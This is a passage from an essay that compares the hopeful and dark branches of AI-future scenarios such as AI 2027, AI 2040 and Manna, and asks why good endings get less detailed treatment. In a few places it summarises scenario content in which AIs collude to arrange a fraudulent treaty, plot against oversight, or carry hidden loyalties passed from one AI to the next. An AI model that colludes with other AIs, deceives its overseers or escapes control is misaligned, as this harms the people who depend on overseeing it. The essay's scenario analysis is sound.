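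The works aren't a random sample, either. People know *Manna* and *AI 2027* partly because they are unusually detailed. One group wrote both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, and the Centre for Future Generations team consulted that group. Authors who write a hopeful ending have presumably thought about it more than most, so these pairs may make hopeful writing in general look better developed than it is. The count also leaves out the many stories that end in disaster and offer no alternative.

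The counts can't show whether hopeful branches are usually sketchier, but they do show that a hopeful branch doesn't have to be shorter. A next step would be to count the other eight endings from the Centre for Future Generations by the same rules, after deciding which ending in each pair is the better one, preferably before looking at the lengths.

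## Why a good ending is harder to write in detail

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 was harder to write than the race ending, but it is much longer. Writers who struggle with a passage sometimes work at it for pages and sometimes write one vague sentence and move on. So anyone who says that hopeful endings are hard to write should specify whether the difficulty lies in the path or the end state, and how it affects the text.

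### Many things have to go right

Tolstoy begins *Anna Karenina* by saying that happy families are all alike, while every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), used the line to explain why people have domesticated so few large animals. A useful animal has to eat cheap food, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a mild temper, stay calm when startled and accept a place in a herd, and failing any one of these requirements rules it out. By Diamond's count, only 14 of 148 candidate species passed.

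If the arrival of powerful AI works the same way, a story of success has to cover every requirement, while a story of failure needs only one to break. The hopeful path should then be longer than the dark one, though the number of requirements doesn't affect the end state.

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* both show why a good ending is harder to write in detail. When China and America consider a deal in the slowdown ending, *AI 2027* lists four ways of checking that neither side cheats, with the drawbacks of each. Spies might miss a hidden training run. Switching off all the chips is easy to check but extremely expensive, monitoring devices on chips can be tampered with, and lie detectors don't work well enough yet. The race ending has no such list, because its treaty is a fraud that the AIs arranged between themselves.

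*Manna* fits this theory badly. Brain's Australia has at least as many requirements, yet he describes its founding in 230 words. The theory can account for this because Brain simply left much of it unexplained. But then it allows for both a long path and a short one with many gaps, so word counts alone can't test it.

The best objection is that failure can also require many things to happen. In the race ending, the committee has to accept superficial fixes, the President has to turn down China's offer, and nobody suspicious can keep enough influence to matter. Someone who expects AIs to be easy to align would say that a good outcome is the default and that disaster takes a string of mistakes. Kokotajlo believes the opposite. He told Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that nobody can build a safe car while spending nothing on seat belts and airbags, and that it is probably impossible to build an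 aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. The long list of requirements for the hopeful ending therefore reflects a belief that disaster is the default, and readers who don't share that belief will think fewer things have to go right.

### The story has to go on

A story can stop once everyone is dead, but if people survive, readers want to know who is in charge and what everybody does all day. The hopeful end state should therefore take longer to describe. It does in *AI 2027*, where much of the extra space goes to the question of who rules.

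Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo what 2036 and 2037 would be like to live through under Plan A, when hardly anyone has a job. He found the material side easy to describe. Large numbers of robots have built new apartment buildings, goods are very cheap, and everybody feels incredibly wealthy compared with ten years earlier. On the social side, he said, "these things are hard to predict." He expects today's political factions to fall apart and new ones to form around different disputes. He also expects some ideologies to die out and others to replace them, partly based on ideas that AIs have discovered, much as the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions changed people's religion as well as their wealth. He expects society to change very fast, though not at the speed of AI thought, since people would still think at their usual speed.

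This answer is sensible, but it is hard to picture anything in it except the apartments. The race ending would not lead anyone to ask him about party politics in 2036.

This explanation contrasts extinction with survival, but people survive in many bad futures. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) interrupts its plot with long extracts from a forbidden book on how the Party keeps power, and it ends with an appendix on the grammar of the official language. *Manna* gives the dimensions of its dormitory rooms to the foot. A writer has as much to explain about a dystopia with survivors as about a utopia, so the explanation works for *AI 2027* but not for *Manna*.

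This explanation also accounts only for why the questions come up, not for why they go unanswered. AI 2027's slowdown ending raises the question of who will rule and gives arguments for two opposite answers, but it doesn't settle on either.

### Readers disagree about what is good

Orwell thought that almost nobody could describe happiness, though he considered Charles Dickens a rare exception. In "Can Socialists Be Happy?", published in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943), he wrote that the Cratchits, the poor family in *A Christmas Carol*, seem to be enjoying themselves, unlike the citizens of William Morris's socialist utopia *News from Nowhere* (1890). He argued that the Cratchits' pleasure is convincing because it is brief and comes as a relief from hardship. Utopian writers, he thought, take something that was good because it was temporary and make it permanent,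 like a man with a toothache who thinks that happiness means not having a toothache. He also noticed that preachers could frighten people badly with hell but fell back on words like "bliss" to describe heaven.

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that utopias sound dull because nobody struggles, homogeneous because the writer can show only a few ways of living, and alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name. His example is B. F. Skinner's *Walden Two* (1948), in which people work four hours a day, choose their own jobs and spend the rest of their time on art and sport. Each of these sounds like an improvement, but Karnofsky found himself imagining fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. Further details, such as communal child-rearing and a taboo on saying thank you, made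 the society less appealing to him.

He also collected written utopias, added some of his own and had several hundred people rate them. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. This is weak evidence that detail puts people off, since the descriptions were short and a score a little under 4 doesn't indicate disgust. The ranking is more interesting, because the best-scoring utopia was mostly about the freedom to do whatever you want without interfering with others, and it mentioned hardly any particular way of living. A utopia built around government scored very badly, although most of the respondents were on the political left.

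Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, went further in "Eutopia is Scary" (2009). He argued that a much better future should frighten us at first. Our morals would horrify many visitors from earlier centuries, and we have no reason to think our generation is the one that got everything right. A future with nothing disturbing in it is probably too much like the present to be much better. If he is right, writers have to choose between a future that readers like and one that is likely to be good.

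The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a way around this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed a few dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities, none of which is official. Karnofsky sees the appeal of this idea but thinks its drawback is that nobody can picture a framework.

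This suggests that an author will either keep the good end state vague or lose readers by describing it in detail. The slowdown ending is close to Nozick in that the government mostly leaves people to find their own way, and some take up religion while others drift into consumerism or rebel against it. Plan A moves the settlement of space into an epilogue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was equally careful in his optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). AI 2027 praises the essay in a footnote but notes how hard he tries to avoid "sci-fi baggage" while predicting a century of progress in a decade. Brain took no such care, and Widerquist expected readers to dislike the spinal implants in his story.

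The AI 2040 epilogue describes a good future in detail, and some of the details have drawn objections. The essay *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* places the future in Plan A between the 95th and 99th percentiles of how well its writer expects things to go. The writer would be grateful for that future but objects that, because people may sell their claims on space, those who are rich when AGI arrives can end up with far more galaxies than everyone else, forever. The essay argues that this inequality would extend to lifespans, since a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and a person with that energy could live roughly a thousand times longer. The writer compares the scheme to Russia's privatization in the 1990s, when ordinary people received vouchers for shares in state companies and sold most of them cheaply, and a few owners gained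 control within a decade. One commenter found the essay too mild, because people with more property would use it to take what the others had left.

Readers also argued about religion in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. One participant defended letting fundamentalists have their share of the universe, arguing that religious wars used to be constant and "live and let live" turned out better than most other arrangements. Another replied that believers would soon ask their AI assistants to keep them faithful, that others would copy them to prove their loyalty, and that their beliefs might then never change. The first participant admitted to looking for rules that a fairly smart person could read in one paragraph and accept as fair, which is a good reason to keep the description of an end state short.

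But these readers engaged with the epilogue, objecting to particular rules and proposing others. The essay on inequality suggests forbidding people to sell their claims, as the law already forbids them to sell their organs, or handing out only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leaving each shell of space beyond that to a later process. Either change would leave the rest of the plan intact. So detail attracts objections without necessarily repelling readers, and a group that asked for criticism should count those objections as success.

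Karnofsky blames the way people describe utopias and doesn't think the idea itself is hopeless. In a follow-up, *Visualizing Utopia*, he tries to describe one that avoids his three pitfalls. He also says that people improve the world one step at a time and feel uneasy about a world that is too many steps away. Plan A takes the reader from the present to the 2030s year by year, which may be why objections to its account of that decade have mostly been about whether such growth could happen, and rarely about whether people would enjoy it.

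### Trouble makes a story

Readers want something to go wrong, and less goes wrong in a good society. Karnofsky thinks the most successful utopias today are *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, and both get most of their action from encounters between a good civilization and a hostile one. A writer drawn to this kind of conflict will spend most of the hopeful branch on the struggle and little of it on the peace that follows.

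The slowdown ending of AI 2027 describes in detail the suspicious AIs, plotting insiders and near-war of 2027 and 2028, then covers the transformation of the whole world in a few paragraphs. In October 2028, after the treaty, people in the story are playing video games and watching films about the war they have just avoided.

*Manna* again does the opposite. Jacob is never in danger once he lands in Australia, yet Brain continues the story for most of four chapters. He uses an old form in which a visitor asks questions and a local answers them, as in Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) and Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), whose hero falls asleep in Boston and wakes there in the year 2000. People will read a guided tour of a place if they want the place badly enough. Bellamy's novel has very little plot, but it sold hundreds of thousands of copies, and its readers founded clubs across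 America to put its ideas into practice.

A good society can also have conflict. Ursula K. Le Guin gave *The Dispossessed* (1974) the subtitle *An Ambiguous Utopia*. Its anarchists have abolished property and government on a barren moon, but a brilliant physicist there still has to fight jealous colleagues and the pressure to conform. A writer could follow the quarrels of the slowdown ending's Oversight Committee into the 2030s without making the future any worse. The need for conflict may affect how much space an author gives to each part of a branch, but it doesn't prevent anyone from writing about a good society at length.

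### Abuses exist already and remedies mostly don't

Brain based Manna's America on scheduling software and employers' desire to save money, and took both further. He had no working example to build on for Australia. Writers of hopeful endings often have to invent institutions, while writers of dark ones can show existing institutions getting worse.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, remedies take up about a quarter of the box on power grabs. The box describes how a leader could replace his staff with loyal AIs, have the army's robots follow his orders, or have each AI build the same secret loyalty into the next. These schemes need only an ambitious person and the existing chain of command. As remedies, developers would train AIs to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, which would require the reliable alignment that nobody in the story has yet. Everyone would also get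 advice of similar quality, and many people would watch over the strongest capabilities. The box ends by admitting that some powerful people may resist and that it is unclear who would win.

If this explanation is right, the hopeful path should be least detailed where it introduces a new institution, and this is true of all three works. Manna hardly describes how Australians make their laws, and AI 2040 has no procedure for settling disputes between America and China. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the other countries in the regime "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", a description that would be hard to turn into a treaty.

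Still, authors can borrow from existing institutions. The diplomats in the slowdown ending consider bodies modeled on the international satellite consortium Intelsat, the physics laboratory CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The citizen's dividend in *AI 2040* has a small precedent in Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. When an author needs a new idea, other people may be working on it too. A commenter on the announcement complained that the group hadn't credited a similar deterrence scheme he had published with two colleagues a year earlier.

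Writers can even extrapolate some policies. In a less polished scenario from 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted sweeping American controls on chip exports. Dark branches also contain plenty of invention, since nobody has built anything like Agent-4.

The dark ending is easier to write in detail because its precedents worked, at least for the people who used them. Dictators have often held on to power for decades. The obvious precedents for Plan A's treaty are the arms agreements between America and Russia, and Russia suspended the last of them, New START, in 2023, three years before it expired. A writer who borrows an institution for a hopeful ending also has to explain why it would work better next time.

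### Whether good things are more alike

Tolstoy's sentence is also a claim about variety. The psychologists Hans Alves, Alex Koch and Christian Unkelbach argued in "Why Good Is More Alike Than Bad" (2017) that good things generally resemble each other more than bad things do. In experiments by members of this group, people arranged words on a computer screen so that similar ones were close together, and they placed the pleasant words closer to each other than the unpleasant ones. The usual list of basic emotions is similarly uneven, with one clearly pleasant entry, happiness, alongside anger, fear, disgust and sadness.

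The three psychologists think this happens largely because good qualities tend to lie in the middle of a scale, with a bad extreme on either side. A room can be far too hot or far too cold, but comfortable rooms are all at about the same temperature. Alexander describes Plan A as a similar middle course, between going so fast that AIs escape control and going so slowly that the treaty collapses. In an early draft he called this pace the "Golden Path", but his colleagues removed the phrase.

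On this view, the hopeful end states should look alike and the dark ones should differ, and the stories fit this fairly well. The Australians in *Manna* get weekly credits and build space elevators, people in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* get a basic income and settle the solar system, and people in *AI 2040* get a dividend and a claim on the galaxies. The bad futures are a windowless dormitory in *Manna*, a biological attack in *AI 2027* and an endless wave of hacking in the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations. A reader of one hopeful ending can guess much of the next, which may be why these endings feel sketchy even when they are long.

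This doesn't show how long either branch should be. The hopeful endings also differ politically, since Australia's joint shareholders have little in common with an unelected committee or an AI that guards the nuclear missiles. And sorting words is a different task from imagining a society.

The good futures may look alike because writers stopped imagining improvements early. The philosophy blog Hands and Cities argues that people tend to picture today's world with its glaring problems fixed and underestimate how much better life could get after that. It compares the gap between this repaired world and the best possible future to "the difference between being asleep and being awake". If that is right, the range of good futures could be enormous, and writers have explored only a small part of it. Most of them would struggle to go further, though, because readers have never experienced such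 a life and would not recognize its details.

### Warning first, hope later

A simpler explanation is that people write these stories to frighten readers into acting and add the hope afterward. Huxley worked in that order, and so did Kokotajlo's group. The news site Semafor described the group's two reports as a gloomy prediction followed by "going one step further". A hopeful part added later would probably get less effort.

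Writing the good ending last doesn't seem to make it sketchy. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on Plan A, by far its longest hopeful path. The Centre for Future Generations planned two endings for every scenario from the start, yet the hopeful ending of Plateau is still the shorter one.

Sharing a beginning with the bad ending can make the hopeful one awkward. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has to start after OpenBrain has built Agent-4. *AI 2040* introduces good decisions years before the crisis, which makes its hopeful path easier to believe, except in its politics.

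An author's purpose matters more than the order of writing. A warning needs a hopeful branch only to show that the disaster is avoidable, which takes just a few good decisions. Officials will question a plan, so it needs inspectors, budgets and dates. Kevin Frazier, who hosts a podcast for Lawfare, introduced *AI 2040* as a report "of a different sort with a different goal". Even so, Axios headlined it as a "new warning", and Larsen told Axios that the world is "currently on track for this really scary status quo". *AI 2040* is still an argument from fear, but it also had to explain what people should do in practice.

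### Where the hopeful branches are thinnest

In all three hopeful branches, the hardest step to believe is that somebody powerful accepts less power. In *Manna*, Australia's government sells half its territory to a private company. In *AI 2027*, the heads of rival firms give up their companies for a seat in somebody else's project, and the committee may or may not give up its control of the AIs. In *AI 2040*, an American president who is ahead in the race agrees to a tie. The dark branches have no such step, because Burger-G's owners, OpenBrain's executives and the politicians around them only have to keep pursuing what they already want.

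Two of the explanations account for this pattern. Success needs many things, at least in these writers' view, including several institutions strong enough to limit people who could refuse to comply. Writers can describe technical requirements at length, as *AI 2040* does with chips, but they have few examples of a leading power slowing down voluntarily, so they stipulate the slowdown, hurry past it or leave it open.

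Plateau is a small test of this explanation. In its hopeful ending, AI disappoints, so nobody acquires enormous power or has to surrender it, and the path has no gap of this kind. One case doesn't prove much, but if the difficulty came from describing happiness, we would expect similar trouble in Plateau.

Disagreement about what is good best explains how authors handle the end state. Kokotajlo's group had a detailed end state but left it out of the main text as a precaution. The distinction between extinction and survival helps explain only *AI 2027*. The similarity of good things explains why hopeful endings feel generic, but not their length. The need for conflict has a minor influence. The idea that hopeful endings get less work because they come last is wrong for these stories.

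These explanations came after the stories, so it is easy to make them fit. A fairer test would be the ten-page scenarios that *AI 2027* asked Anthropic and OpenAI to write. Writers at those companies would presumably expect alignment to be easier, so their path to a good ending should be shorter. If their scenarios still didn't explain how the companies come to accept limits on themselves, the difficulty would lie in the politics of AI rather than in one group of forecasters' pessimism.

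### Whether to draw the picture at all

Some thinkers have argued that nobody should describe the good society in detail, even if they can. Karl Marx joked in his 1873 afterword to *Capital* about a reviewer who had reproached him for analyzing existing facts instead of writing recipes "for the cook-shops of the future". He thought that workers would create new institutions as they struggled, and that a plan made beforehand would mostly reflect its author's own society. He wrote in praise of the Paris Commune of 1871 that the working class had no ready-made utopias to introduce by decree.

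Theodor Adorno, a German philosopher of the Frankfurt School, had a related worry. He thought that people shaped by a bad society would imagine happiness in its terms, so the honest way to speak of utopia was to say what is wrong with the existing world. He compared this restraint to the biblical ban on images of God. He did offer a picture in *Minima Moralia* (1951), of somebody lying on the water and looking at the sky, and his only firm demand was that nobody should go hungry.

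The Australia in Brain's Manna is decent evidence for Adorno's view. Its people are free from work, and they have a shopping catalog, weekly credits and fashion designers competing for fame. This looks a lot like American consumer life in 2003 without the retail jobs.

Karl Popper raised a political objection in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that people can agree on the worst evils more easily than on the ideal society, so governments should fight the evils one at a time. He also warned that rulers who are certain about the ideal are tempted to crush anyone in the way. Karnofsky isn't persuaded, because people with strong views about present-day policy run the same risk and few critics tell them to stop having views. That is a fair point about certainty in general, but it doesn't address a small committee with superintelligent advisers, which could carry out a mistaken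 plan far more thoroughly than any government could in 1945.

Modern writers about AI have their own version of Marx's refusal. Some, including one *AI 2040* author for the most part, would leave the philosophical questions to capable AIs, and others want to postpone the big decisions. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, though it also discusses ways to steer the future well. A commenter on the announcement made a similar case against total research transparency, since nobody can take back a published method. When experts disagree this much, plans that people can amend later are safer.

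The reply is that governments can't wait for people to agree on what is good. Alexander argues that a government can't sensibly regulate AI, or even react to it, without knowing what it is aiming for. He borrows Milton Friedman's idea that real change happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. Karnofsky adds that people who think only about how badly things could go will make worse decisions, because they won't feel how much is at stake.

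Marx and Adorno both softened their opposition to describing utopia. In 1875 Marx sketched an early communist economy in which workers would receive certificates for the hours they had worked and exchange them for goods. Adorno, in a 1964 radio conversation with the philosopher Ernst Bloch, conceded that the ban on depicting utopia does harm, because people who may never describe it can lose the sense that it is possible. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright later looked for a middle course in *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), which studies partial examples that already exist, such as worker cooperatives and city budgets that residents help to decide. Hopeful AI scenarios could use more of these examples, since people have already tried them and seen how they fail.

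The objection is much stronger against detailed end states than against detailed paths. Readers need the details to check a plan for verifying chips, and a mistake in that plan shows up early, but a mistake about how to divide the galaxies might not show up until it is permanent. An author could therefore describe the path in detail and leave most of the end state to the people who will live in it, as the essay on inequality proposes with its shells of space.

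But keeping the future open also takes institutions. For thousands of years, somebody has to stop the first settlers from claiming the later shells. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the members of the Oversight Committee probably agree on who should control the AIs after the election, but the public does not.
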